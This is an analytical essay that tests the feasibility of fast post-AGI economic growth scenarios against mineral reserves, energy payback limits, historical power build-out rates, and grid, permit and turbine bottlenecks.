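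The standard figures for mineral resources and reserves come from the US Geological Survey's annual *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*. A resource is a concentration of a mineral that miners can extract profitably now or may be able to in future. Reserves are the part they could extract profitably today, even if nobody has built a mine there. Reserves therefore grow when prices rise or methods improve, and a scenario that needs more than current reserves may still be possible at a higher cost.

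The reserve figures are also rougher than they look, because USGS compiles them from governments, companies and journals instead of measuring reserves itself. It sometimes repeats an old number for years when nobody has published a new one.

The robots in *AI 2027* would need only a small share of the world's copper output. If copper made up a tenth of their mass, the 720,000 tonnes of robots built in a year would contain 72,000 tonnes of it. That is 0.3% of the roughly 23 million tonnes that mines produced worldwide in 2025 (Flanagan 2026, *Copper*, a chapter of the USGS survey). Copper supply would be more likely to limit a much larger power supply.

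### Scarce elements in solar power

Damon Binder's 2026 series on the growth of an automated economy, the source of the earlier figure of 6,000 TW for solar power on all land, includes such a test. It covers a solar power system with batteries and long power lines, designed to use as little material as possible. The last column here divides Binder's reserve figures by the amount needed per TW, for comparison with today's 20 TW.

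| Element | Needed for 18 TW (million tonnes) | For 100 TW | For 1,000 TW | For 6,000 TW | Reserves | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 or less | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
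| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

Caesium and iodine run short first because the design's light-absorbing layers contain both. Tuck (*Cesium*, 2026) puts caesium reserves below 200,000 tonnes of oxide, which matches Binder's 190,000 tonnes of metal. Rubidium can often replace caesium, but Tuck notes it is no easier to obtain. Binder expects engineers could design cells without caesium.

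Iodine is less of a problem, since seawater contains enormous amounts of it. Extracting it from seawater would cost more than getting it from current sources, but the design needs only 0.09 grams per watt of average output. That much iodine costs about 0.6 cents at the 2025 import price of $68 a kilogram in USGS's *Iodine* (2026), so even a hundredfold price increase would add only about 60 cents per watt.

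Binder argues that copper would run short only after panels covered most of the world's land. That holds only if miners find much more copper. Flanagan reports 1.5 billion tonnes in identified resources, enough for about 1,700 TW of panels, which would cover just over a quarter of the land. An estimated 3.5 billion tonnes of undiscovered copper, which Binder's table leaves out, would raise the total capacity to about 5,700 TW. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium conductor needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current but weighs half as much.

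A design that used ten times as much copper per watt as the thin one would exhaust today's copper reserves at about 110 TW. The figures for large build-outs therefore depend on engineers making the thin design work.

### How fast mines can grow

A scenario can stay well within reserves and still need more material per year than mines produce. Expanding Binder's system from 18 to 100 TW in one year would take 72 million tonnes of copper, three times what the world now mines annually. The panels last only a year, and without recycling, replacing an 18 TW system every year would use about 70% of today's copper output and exhaust iodine reserves in four years.

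Mine output has never grown nearly as fast as these scenarios require. USGS puts lithium production at 290,000 tonnes in 2025, compared with 6,100 tonnes outside the United States in 1994. These figures imply a doubling about every five and a half years, but actual growth was slower because the 1994 figure omits the United States, a major producer. Production of rare earths, which are used in electric motor magnets, doubled only about every 12 years over the same period.

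The International Tin Association's *Tin Production Costs Report 2026* (2026) lists 12 new mines that should add 34,800 tonnes of tin a year by 2030. Those mines would take more than six years to produce the tin for 18 TW.

A large new mine has typically taken more than ten years to go from discovery to first output, and construction has taken only the last few. AI and robots might shorten the exploration, studies and permitting that take up most of that time, but they would still have to remove the rock above the ore and build the processing plant. A scenario in which material use grows tenfold in a year or two therefore needs an explanation of how mines open that fast, even if the world has plenty of ore.

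### Poorer ores and the end of cheap oil

Miners usually take the best ore first. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, so a tonne of metal now takes about 200 tonnes of rock. Binder estimates that doubling the economy would push the ore grade at new mines down to 0.37%, and a tenfold expansion would push it to about 0.15%. At 0.15%, mining a tonne of copper would take about 3.3 times as much equipment as it does today. Below roughly 0.1%, most copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

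Before that point, poorer ores slow growth very little. In Binder's model of a fully automated economy using today's production methods, costlier metal mining lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year, which adds little more than a week to a doubling time of ten and a half months. Mining accounts for only about 4% of the supply chain for new equipment, and iron, the metal an industrial economy needs most, is abundant.

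One reader of the series objected that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Binder gives no estimate for either metal. The objection would matter only after miners had used up the ore deposits. Most of the gold ever mined also still exists as jewellery and bullion, which electronics makers could buy. The minimal solar design uses neither metal, but other electronics do, so a full check would have to include gold and silver.

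Oil is a more serious limit because people burn it, whereas most of the copper ever mined is still in use. Binder calculates that building the world's existing factories, buildings and machines took about 500 billion barrels, a third of all the oil ever extracted. Quadrupling the economy would mean building three times as much again, which would take another 1,500 billion barrels. That is all the oil companies could still recover, before counting what people would burn in the meantime.

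Another reader pointed out that industry can already turn coal or gas into oil. Binder replied that the limit describes only today's production methods and that plenty of substitutes exist. Gas would last through an eight- to tenfold expansion and coal for longer, but burning them on that scale would greatly worsen global warming. A scenario with several doublings therefore has to include a switch to electricity, and the speed of that switch depends on the energy needed to make the equipment.

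### The minimum energy of a material

Turning iron ore into iron requires separating iron from oxygen. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for this, called the Gibbs free energy of the reaction, that no technology can go below. Real processes always use more.

The best steel and aluminium plants already use within about a factor of two of the physical minimum energy. Binder puts that minimum at 6.6 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram for steel, against about 13 MJ in today's production. For aluminium the minimum is 29 MJ per kilogram, and smelting uses about 54 MJ. The gap has barely changed in decades. Narrowing it takes more heat-recovery equipment, which itself takes energy and materials to build.

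Other materials have more room for improvement, though the gains may be hard to achieve. Producers still make titanium by an old, energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed. In copper production, much of the energy goes into crushing rock, so the chemical minimum is a poor predictor of the metal's cost.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the energy needed to make the robots in *AI 2027*, which the earlier power calculation left out. Motors and electronics take more energy per kilogram to make than plain steel. If the average is 100 MJ per kilogram, a 60 kg robot takes 6,000 MJ to make, as much as it uses in about four and a half months of running at 500 watts. Making 12 million a year would take an average of 2.3 GW, a small load for any industrial country.

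### Energy payback as a speed limit

Energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to produce the energy used in building it. Suppose that each watt of capacity takes *E* joules to build. One watt delivers one joule a second, so it repays this energy in *E* seconds, and the payback time *T* is *E* seconds. A system with capacity *P* delivers *P* joules a second, enough to build *P*/*E* watts of new capacity each second. If all its output goes into expansion, it grows at a continuous rate of 1/*T*, and nothing can make it grow faster without energy from elsewhere:

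growth rate ≤ 1/*T*, so doubling time ≥ 0.693 × *T*

Energy systems built today take around one year to produce as much energy as was used to make them, so an economy that relies on them for its own growth needs at least eight months to double. Binder estimates 1.6 years for solar farms, using US national accounts to trace energy through the whole supply chain. The same method gives about a month for machine-tool makers to recoup their own inputs.

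If new energy supply takes a year to generate the energy used to build it, a zone in *AI 2027* that doubled annually would have to use about 69% of its energy output to build more supply, leaving 31% for robots, data centres and everything else. The one-month doubling in romeo's scenario requires new supply to generate that energy in less than 44 days. This limit matters only once an automated economy outgrows the existing power supply, which could provide the 10 GW calculated earlier for the robots of 2029.

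Cheaper energy equipment alone would not allow unlimited growth. In Binder's model, making all energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then become the limit.

### A solar system that repays its energy in ten days

Today's panels contain a lot of glass, metal and silicon so that they can survive outdoors for 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to be worth building, so Binder designs every component for one year of service.

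The panel is a plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. It has two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, and each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. At a sunny site the panel would deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre. Making a square metre of the film alone takes about 4 MJ, which it would generate in little more than a day.

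Building the equipment that delivers the power takes more energy than building the equipment that collects it. With a 1,000 km transmission line and batteries for the night, each watt takes 0.9 MJ to build, nearly two thirds of it for cables, converters, towers and other electrical equipment. The system generates that much energy in 10.4 days. This would fall to 3.4 days if factories made every material with the thermodynamic minimum of energy. At the energy use of today's factories, it would take 4.3 days with the panels next to the factories and no long line, and 28 days with a 3,000 km line.

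Factories slow growth further because they also take energy to build. An aluminium smelting cell that lasts a year takes as much energy to build as passes through it in about 16 days. In an economy growing at a continuous rate *g* per day, the average machine is only 1/*g* days old, so it has had little time to spread that cost over its output. Binder sums this over 36 processes and gets an equation for *g*:

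10.4 *g* + 154 *g*² = 1

The first term is the energy needed to make the solar power system, and the second is the energy needed to build the factories that make it. The solution is a growth rate of about 5.4% a day. At that rate, building the smelting cells adds more than 80% to the energy needed for each kilogram of aluminium.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
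| Energy to make the solar system | 7 days |
| The same, with processing and installation delays | 9 days |
| Energy to make the system and its factories | 13 days |
| The same, with processing and construction delays | 16 days |
| System and factories as heavy as today's, without delays | 32 days |

Binder also varied the design and added transport delays of up to 12 days at each step of the supply chain. The doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month. Nuclear and fossil plants could in theory make back the energy used to build them about as quickly, but nuclear plants take too long to build and fossil fuels run out.

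### The parts that do not exist yet

No one has built this system, and its design assumes abundant robot labour. Binder used Anthropic's Claude models to help design it and to estimate how large the factories would be and how long they would take to build. Perovskite cells with two absorbing layers have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but no factory makes them on a large scale, and the film would have to keep out moisture for a year outdoors.

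The batteries store energy by turning iron oxide into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. One of their catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, far short of the 8,760 hours in a year. Binder estimates that replacing it with a simpler catalyst would reduce the share of energy recovered from about 55% to 50%, so the design could still work without the original.

A reader objected that four hours of batteries, the amount in an earlier solar calculation in the series, could not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. Judging by the energy devoted to its batteries, the minimal design stores about 12 hours of average output, enough for the night but not for several cloudy days. Storing three days' output would raise the payback time from 10 days to about 20, not counting the extra panels needed to charge the larger batteries.

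Construction time is the most doubtful input. Binder assumes that most factories take two to three weeks to build and the hottest furnaces up to five weeks. If every factory took eight months, as Tesla's Shanghai plant did, Binder's equations would give a doubling time of about 40 days. The economy would then double about six times while each factory was being built, so owners would have to commit materials for an economy about 70 times larger than the one they had when work began.

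Even the fastest of these doubling times is far longer than the half-day that *AI 2027* mentions for something like engineered algae. Some algae do double every couple of hours, but they cannot generate electricity or send energy over long distances. Binder argues that advanced nanotechnology would face the same storage and transmission requirements as the solar design. If it could do all its work where the sunlight falls, energy payback alone would allow doubling times of several days.

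## How fast power generation has been built

Binder's solar design shows how fast an energy system could double in theory, using equipment that nobody has built yet. The rate test uses the historical record of how fast people have added power plants. A tester picks the fastest comparable build-outs and calculates how many times faster the scenario would have to add capacity.

### Four fast build-outs

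France turned to nuclear power after the oil crisis of 1973 and connected about 40 reactors between 1980 and 1987. American developers rushed to build gas plants around 2000, just after wholesale electricity markets opened to competition. China built coal plants through the 2000s to supply its growing industry, and it now adds solar farms faster than any country has added any kind of plant.

| Episode | Years | GW added a year | Share of the country's existing capacity | Extra electricity as a share of yearly supply |
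|---|---|---|---|---|
| French nuclear | 1980–87 | 5 (7 in 1981) | 6–8% | 9.8% at the peak |
| US gas | 2000–04 | 40 (nearly 60 in 2002) | 5% | under 1% |
| Chinese coal | 2006–11 | 60 (90 in 2006) | 8% | 9% |
| Chinese solar | 2025 | 315 | 9% | 3% |
| Chinese solar, forecast | 2026 | 180–240 | 5–6% | 2% |

The last row is a forecast that China's solar industry association made early in 2026. The association expected a fall because new solar farms had lost their guaranteed prices in mid-2025.

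The table lists capacity and output separately because capacity can grow much faster than output, as the American row shows. Developers built far more gas plants than the market needed, and many stood idle for much of the year. Gas-fired output rose by only about 30 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, although the new plants could have produced nearly ten times that.

Near-term claims about power for AI look small compared with these episodes. At the average pace of the gas boom, Anthropic's 50 GW for the United States by 2028 would take about 15 months to build, and CSIS's most aggressive case, 83.7 GW by 2030, would take about two years. Any shortfall is more likely to come from waits for turbines and grid connections. The 20 million robots calculated for *AI 2027* would draw about 10 GW on average, and China could build enough solar to supply that in less than four months at its 2025 pace.

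### Why a gigawatt of solar is worth less than a gigawatt of nuclear

*Historical diffusion of nuclear, wind and solar power in different national contexts* (Vinichenko, Jewell, Jacobsson and colleagues, 2023) gives world average capacity factors of 79% for nuclear, 22% for wind and 11% for solar. At these rates, a gigawatt of nuclear capacity produces about 6.9 TWh a year and a gigawatt of solar about 1 TWh. China's 315 GW of new panels should produce about 300 TWh a year, or 3% of the roughly 10,000 TWh the country uses.

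By this conversion, the panels match about 44 GW of reactors, which is more reactor capacity than the world has ever connected in a year. The World Nuclear Association's *Assessment of overall global nuclear capacity* says that adding 65.3 GW a year would be about double the mid-1980s peak, which implies a peak of about 33 GW.

The capacity factor also depends on the site. Regional averages for solar run from 10% to 17%, and panels that follow the sun in a desert can reach about 25%. A scenario with solar farms in deserts may need fewer than half as many panels as it would at the world-average capacity factor, but it needs long power lines as well as batteries for the night.

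The ranking of power technologies by growth rate can depend on whether growth is measured in capacity or in electricity generated. Vinichenko and colleagues estimated the fastest growth of each technology in every country that had adopted it. Solar's median was 8.2 megawatts of capacity a year for each TWh of national electricity supply, more than twice nuclear's 3.3. But nuclear's median growth in electricity generated was 2.6% of national supply a year, about three times solar's 0.8%.

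### Scaling to the size of the economy

France and the United States built reactors at about the same speed in gigawatts. The United States added 52 GW of reactors in its busiest decade, or about 5 GW a year, according to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). But the American electricity system was about eight times the size of the French one, so that rate transformed French electricity and made a much smaller difference in the United States.

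A larger economy has more steelworks, engineers and money, so it should be able to build more. A small country's record therefore has to be scaled up before it can be used to test a claim about a large one. Researchers scale it by dividing the yearly additions by the size of the electricity system, by GDP or by population, and the result depends heavily on which they choose.

The energy researchers Qvist and Brook scaled France's nuclear build rate by GDP. If the world expanded nuclear power at that relative rate, it could have emissions-free electricity within 34 years, according to The Regulatory Review's *How Soon Can the World's Electricity Go Carbon-Free?* (2015). Scaled by electricity supply instead, France's best pace was 9.8% a year, at which new plants would match the world's present supply in about ten years. Part of the gap between the two estimates exists because France could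 not sustain that peak for long. The rest is probably because the world now uses more electricity per dollar of GDP than France did.

Measuring growth in output per person gives another ranking. Sustainability by Numbers' *Can solar and wind ever match the rollout rates of nuclear power* finds that solar and wind output per person grew faster in the leading countries between 2013 and 2023 than nuclear had in most countries during its boom, but more slowly than nuclear had in France and Sweden.

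For a post-AGI scenario, I would mainly measure build rates as a share of the electricity system, since the claims are usually about multiplying that system. GDP is a useful second check because it approximates the resources available for building. It becomes less reliable once robots do the building, and the output of the industries that make steel, cables and machines would then be a better base.

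Small systems also grow faster than large ones. Vinichenko and colleagues found the highest wind and solar rates in smaller countries, such as Portugal, where wind grew by 2.9% of supply a year. In systems larger than about 1,000 TWh a year, roughly the size of Japan's, neither technology grew by more than 1.1% of supply a year. So a tester should compare a special economic zone like those in *AI 2027* with small countries, and a claim about the whole world with the largest countries or continents.

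### How climate researchers set a bound

Climate researchers developed these tests for their own scenarios, which use computer models of the energy system to calculate how the world could limit warming to 1.5 or 2 °C. Many of these scenarios include a very fast expansion of low-carbon power. Several groups have compared that expansion with past build rates.

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012), in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies*, compared how much a technology grows with how long the growth takes. Their data covered eight technologies, including oil refineries, coal plants, jet aircraft, cars and light bulbs. New technologies tend to follow an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then a levelling off. Wilson and colleagues fitted a standard S-curve, the logistic function, to each technology's cumulative capacity:

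*y* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *K* is the final level, *b* sets the steepness and *t*₀ is the midpoint, when growth is fastest. The time from 10% to 90% of the final level, Δ*t*, is ln 81 / *b*, or about 4.4/*b*. To compare technologies from different eras, they divided *K* by the world's energy use at the midpoint.

Wilson and colleagues found that a technology's final size closely followed 25.74 × e^(0.15Δ*t*), where Δ*t* is the duration of its growth in years. On this curve, a technology that grew for ten years longer ended up about 4.5 times as large. Worldwide, Δ*t* ranged from 19 years for nuclear power to 64 years for cars.

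They then fitted the same curves to the growth of low-carbon power in eight climate scenarios, and found that it was slower than past growth. Nuclear power in the scenarios took more than 85 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, compared with 19 years in the past. One possible reason is that modellers cap how fast each technology may grow. The evidence is thin, since the historical line is based on eight points, and the difference shrinks when the comparison includes only power plants. The method also leaves out technologies that are still growing exponentially, so solar power is missing from the historical line.

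*A critical review of global decarbonization scenarios* (Loftus, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) compared the yearly capacity additions in 17 scenarios, scaled to GDP, with historical rates. Most scenarios stayed within the historical range. Three that relied heavily on wind and solar and excluded nuclear power, carbon capture or both needed 5 to 23 GW a year for each trillion dollars of GDP, which was 1.4 to 15 times faster than any rate on record. The review also found that most of the scenarios gave little attention to the practical constraints on decarbonization.

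Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, looked for the steepest point on each country's curve. They took three steps:

1. Leave out the years before a technology reaches 1% of a country's electricity, because early growth is erratic.
2. Fit S-curves to the remaining years and check whether the country has passed the midpoint.
3. Where it has, record the growth at the midpoint as a share of the country's total electricity supply that year.

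Growth typically peaked at 0.8% of electricity supply a year for onshore wind and 0.6% for solar. The Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, an account of the study, lists the fastest countries as Ireland at 2.6% for wind and Chile at 1.8% for solar. Among large countries, growth rarely passed 1.5% for wind or 1.1% for solar. Countries that started later did not grow faster, even though they could buy cheaper and better equipment.

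Half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C need solar power to grow worldwide by more than 1.4% a year, which is faster than any large country had managed, and a quarter need more than 3.3%. Cherp and colleagues therefore concluded that the scenarios were too optimistic, although Wilson and colleagues had earlier found them too cautious.

Wilson and colleagues compared total growth over decades, while Cherp and colleagues compared the steepest years. A scenario can look slow by the first measure if its growth continues for a century. *Comparing future patterns of energy system change in 2 °C scenarios* (van Sluisveld, 2015) warns that the conclusions of such studies are hard to compare because their methods and data differ. Results also depend on the choice of scenarios. *Exploring the Feasibility of Low-Carbon Scenarios Using Historical Energy Transitions Analysis* applied Wilson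 and colleagues' test to another set, in which wind power grew faster than some past technologies had, even with growth capped at 20% a year.

The steepest-year measure suits post-AGI scenarios better because these scenarios cover only a few years and have to reach their top speed quickly. The two measures are linked by the logistic curve, on which the steepest yearly growth is about 1.1 × *K*/Δ*t*. Suppose a new source grows to supply as much electricity as the world uses today, with the same Δ*t* as nuclear power, 19 years. Its growth would peak at about 5.8% of today's supply a year. Vinichenko and colleagues found that nuclear power's fastest worldwide growth was 1.4% of supply a year. Solar power has since passed that, and the panels installed worldwide in 2025 should add about 2%.

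### Doubling the world's electricity

Nuclear plants produced 2,812 TWh in 2025, or 8.9% of world electricity, according to the explainer site The Primer Desk. That puts total generation at about 31,600 TWh. Doubling it means adding plants that produce the same amount again each year. The table assumes these plants are added evenly over one, four or ten years and run at world average capacity factors. It leaves out the plants needed to replace old ones.

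| Time to double | Extra output each year | Share of today's supply | If all nuclear | If all solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 31,600 TWh | 100% | 4,570 GW a year | 32,800 GW a year |
| 4 years | 7,900 TWh | 25% | 1,140 GW a year | 8,200 GW a year |
| 10 years | 3,160 TWh | 10% | 460 GW a year | 3,280 GW a year |

The world installed roughly 650 GW of solar panels in 2025. Doubling world electricity generation with solar alone would take five times that rate over ten years, 13 times over four years, or 50 times over one year. With nuclear plants alone, doubling over the same periods would take 14, 35 or 140 times the peak construction rate of the 1980s.

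Countries have doubled their electricity use in ten years before. According to Rhodium Group, American electricity demand grew 9.3% a year in the 1950s and 7.3% a year in the 1960s, rates that double demand in about eight years and ten years. World output also roughly doubled during the 1960s, although it started from less than a tenth of today's level. Under the four categories used for testing claims, a ten-year doubling is close to consistent with the record, though the starting point is now much larger.

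Doubling electricity output in four years requires growth of 19% a year. China came closest among large countries, doubling its output in about five years, from 2002 to 2007, mostly with coal. Doubling world output in four years would be somewhat faster than any precedent. Doubling it in one year would add electricity about ten times as fast, relative to the size of the system, as French nuclear power did at its peak.

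These comparisons assume that the same amount is added every year, but real industries speed up. Suppose solar power alone doubled the world's electricity supply in ten years, with yearly installations growing by a constant percentage from 650 GW. That percentage would have to be about 28%, which is close to the average over the past decade. But in the tenth year the industry would install about 7,800 GW and add about 12% of the doubled supply, a larger share than France added at its peak. So whether solar can double the world's electricity in ten years depends on whether its growth stays exponential or levels off, as it had in most of the countries that Cherp and colleagues studied.

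At the rate American power generation grew in the 1950s, a hundredfold increase like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would take about 52 years.

### Whether the record is a ceiling

Solar power in China has already exceeded one of these bounds. Cherp and colleagues found that solar growth in large countries rarely exceeded 1.1% of supply a year, and four years later China reached about 3%. The world added about 800 GW of solar and wind in 2025, or 4 to 7 GW for each trillion dollars of GDP, depending on how one converts currencies. That is already near the bottom of the range that Loftus and colleagues called unprecedented.

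Vinichenko and colleagues tested their method using only the data available in 1974 for nuclear power, 2005 for wind and 2015 for solar. Growth in Asia, Europe and the world in 2021 still stayed within the bounds set by the national rates known at those dates, although nuclear power in Europe had briefly grown faster in the 1980s. The researchers don't treat past rates as a hard limit, but they argue that anyone who projects an unprecedented rate should explain what new mechanism would produce it.

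In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) revised the method after the recent surge. They found that growth often comes in pulses, so a country whose growth seems to have peaked may speed up again when policy changes. They simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each and trained a statistical model to infer worldwide growth from the early records of individual countries. Using data up to 2015, the model projected that solar would supply 4.8% of world electricity in 2023, and the actual share was 5.3%. Simple exponential and S-curve projections gave 12% and 1.5%, respectively.

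Jakhmola and colleagues note that a model built on past trends can't capture sudden breaks, such as geopolitical upheaval. AGI would be such a break. Scenario writers can argue that robots would end the shortage of workers. They can also point out that many past build-outs ran short of customers, whereas an automated industry would buy all the electricity it could get.

The evidence suggests that demand limited past build rates. France slowed its reactor programme once it had more nuclear power than it needed, and the American gas boom ended in a glut. Nuclear power grew fastest when oil crises gave rich countries a strong reason to build. Chinese factories can already make more than 1,000 GW of solar panels a year, well above what the world installs. In May 2025, China connected about 93 GW of solar as developers hurried to connect their farms before guaranteed prices ended. A full year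 at that pace would add about 11% of the country's electricity supply, slightly more than France's record. But the pace overstates the speed of construction, because developers had started many of those farms months earlier and left the last step until the deadline.

The evidence on workers is weaker, because none of these studies separates the effect of labour from those of money, policy and demand. Robots could install panels on more sites at once, but several things that held back past builders would hold back robots too.

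Construction time is one limit on how fast power generation can be built. French reactors took about six years to build, and the expansion the government decided on in 1974 peaked in 1980 and 1981. A scenario that uses the French build rate has to allow for that delay first. A reactor's foundations, vessel and piping depend on each other, so extra workers shorten the job only up to a point. Solar farms avoid most of this problem because crews can work on thousands of sections in parallel.

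The factories that make the equipment also have to expand before power plants can be built faster. Existing solar panel factories could supply about a third of the panels needed each year for a ten-year doubling, an eighth for a four-year doubling and 3% for a one-year doubling. In the one-year case, factory capacity would have to grow about thirtyfold, and builders would have to install everything the factories made, within twelve months. The makers of glass, cables and transformers would need to expand too.

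Material and energy limits depend on the design. Today's solar farms use roughly 3 tonnes of copper per megawatt, so 32,800 GW would take about 100 million tonnes. That is about 40% of the world's annual mine output if the build is spread over ten years, and slightly more than all of it if the build takes four. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, and a design as thin as Binder's would use far less.

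Binder estimates that a solar farm takes 1.6 years to generate as much energy as was used to build it. At that rate, building the 32,800 GW would take about 50,000 TWh before the panels had produced much, which is nearly 30% of all the energy people now use in a year. Spread over ten years, it is about 3% of current annual use each year, which existing supplies could cover.

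## Telling physical limits from permits and queues

Past build rates reflect both physical limits and delays that people could remove, such as waits for permits, turbines and grid connections. AGI might shorten only some of these delays, so a tester has to identify which ones before using past rates to judge a scenario's date.

### Splitting a lead time

Queue time covers waits with different cures, so it helps to split a lead time into three parts instead of two:

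- permission, the time an authority takes to decide whether the project may go ahead
- the wait for a slot, the time until a supplier or construction crew gets to the order
- physical work, the time needed to make, install and test the equipment

A government can end a wait for a permit in a day by changing the rule. A wait in a supplier's queue shrinks only when suppliers add capacity or other customers drop out. Faster crews can shorten physical work, but not below the minimum time the process requires.

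Few projects publish separate times for physical work, permits and queues, so a tester has to estimate them by comparing projects. If two places with different rules build the same plant, the difference in lead time is a rough measure of the time permits add. Emergencies show how fast a project can go when a government waives reviews and puts it ahead of others. Germany opened its first terminal for importing liquefied gas in December 2022, ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although such projects usually take several years. The fastest project on record gives an upper limit on the time the physical work needs, because that project completed all the physical work within its lead time.

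The build times of fast projects often leave out earlier work. The German terminal relied on a specialised ship that already existed. xAI says it built the first phase of Colossus, its Memphis data centre, in 122 days in 2024, but it started with an empty factory building and bought finished chips. A scenario that needs hundreds of such projects at once must also allow time to make the ships, buildings and chips.

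Parts of a project's timeline can also overlap. If a developer on the same day applies for a permit that takes two years and orders a turbine that takes five years to arrive, abolishing the permit saves no time.

### Binder's rule

To estimate how fast an automated economy could grow, Binder counts the time needed to make and install equipment and ignores order backlogs. For a large transformer, Binder counts the three months it spends in the factory, even though customers wait years for one. Binder also leaves out all regulatory and administrative time, and assumes robot crews work around the clock at the fastest pace anyone has demonstrated.

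Some processes still take a minimum amount of time. Concrete and furnace linings have to cure, crops have to grow, and new chip factories need time before they can reliably make working chips. Binder also allows time for commissioning, the testing and adjustment before a plant reaches full output, but cuts it to about a third of its present length.

A simple model shows how much this choice matters. Suppose equipment produces its own value in new equipment each year, and each new piece takes *τ* years to come into use. The growth rate *g* then satisfies *g* = e^(−*gτ*). With a three-month delay, the stock of equipment doubles in about ten months. If a tester mistakes a five-year order backlog for build time, the estimated doubling time rises to 2.6 years.

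Binder's rule suits an economy that has been growing for a while, because transformer makers would have expanded along with their customers. It is too generous for the first year or two after AGI, when suppliers still have full order books. A timeline for those years should include the backlog and explain how it clears.

### Power for AI data centres

Power supply to AI data centres in 2025 and 2026 involves all three kinds of delay, which the table lists separately. The table's figures for the remaining work are rough estimates.

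| Delay | Length now | What a rule change would remove | What more factories or crews would cure | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting a US power plant to the grid | about 5 years | much of the 3 years before a connection agreement | shortages of lines and substations, over several years | building the plant and its connection, 1 to 2 years |
| Large gas turbine | about 5 years | almost nothing | most of the wait, starting in 2028 at the earliest | casting, assembly and testing, perhaps a year |
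| Large transformer | 2 to 3 years | almost nothing | most of the wait, in 2 to 3 years | about 3 months in the factory |
| On-site power from small gas turbines | 1.5 to 3 years | the air permit, if it takes longer than the turbine | most of the wait for the turbine | manufacture and installation, several months |
| Texas pause on connecting data centres | 4 months by early December 2026 | all of it | nothing | the shortage of power plants and lines |

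### Grid connections

Before a new power plant can connect to an American grid, engineers study whether the lines can carry its output and which upgrades its owner must pay for. Applicants wait in a queue for these studies. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted 2,061 GW of proposed plants and storage in the queues at the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. The median project that signed a connection agreement that year had applied well over three years earlier. Reaching commercial operation took more than five years from application.

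Most of the first three years is therefore spent getting permission and waiting. The roughly two years after the agreement include construction, but also waits for equipment, finance and grid upgrades, so the physical work takes less time than that.

Recent reforms show how much a rule change can do. The federal energy regulator adopted new interconnection procedures in 2023, and most regions began using them the next year. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), from a data firm that works with the laboratory, reports that plants opening in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 for plants that opened in 2025. Projects that withdrew did so after 21 months, down from 40 in 2024. The reform probably explains much of why projects now withdraw sooner, but the shorter wait for completed plants is weaker evidence of its effect, because most of them applied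 under the old rules.

AI might do the studies much faster, and many grid operators already use AI software and automation for them. Any substation the studies show is needed would still have to be built.

The size of the queue is a poor guide to how much capacity developers will build. Of the capacity they applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025, and they had withdrawn 75%. A scenario writer who assumes that only paperwork is delaying the 2,061 GW in the queue would overstate the supply several times over.

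### Turbines and transformers

GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, had a backlog of 116 GW in mid-2026, up from 100 GW three months earlier, and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). If that backlog fills the four and a half years to the end of 2030, the company will deliver about 26 GW a year. It expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of 2026 (dpa-AFX, *KI-Stromhunger*, 2026), so orders are still outpacing deliveries.

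A Mitsubishi Power executive told S&P Global that worldwide demand for gas-fired capacity has passed 100 GW a year, up from an average of 30 GW a year in the decade before COVID-19. An Electric Power Research Institute expert cited in Developments Today's *A core piece of the power buildout is entering a supply squeeze* puts the wait at about five years for a large turbine and 18 to 36 months for a smaller one.

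Almost all of the five-year delivery time for a turbine is spent waiting for a manufacturing slot. Semafor reported that delivery times had doubled in about a year, after orders in the Americas rose fivefold between 2023 and 2024. The work of making a turbine can't have changed that much in that time.

More factories would shorten the wait, but slowly. BloombergNEF expects manufacturing capacity to grow 59% for the largest turbines and about 40% for smaller types by 2030, which is about 53% overall. If the industry could make 60 GW a year before expanding, which is twice the old average demand, that growth would bring it to about 92 GW a year, still short of present demand. Tom's Hardware expects no relief from the current expansions before 2028.

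The tightest limits on turbine production now come before final assembly, in the supply of blades, forgings and special alloys. The blades in the hottest part of a large turbine are often single crystals of metal, which a foundry makes by cooling each casting slowly from one end. Utility Dive also reports shortages of castings, factory space and skilled workers. Robots could supply the labour and build the factory halls, but a scenario in which turbine output triples in a year must also include more foundry capacity.

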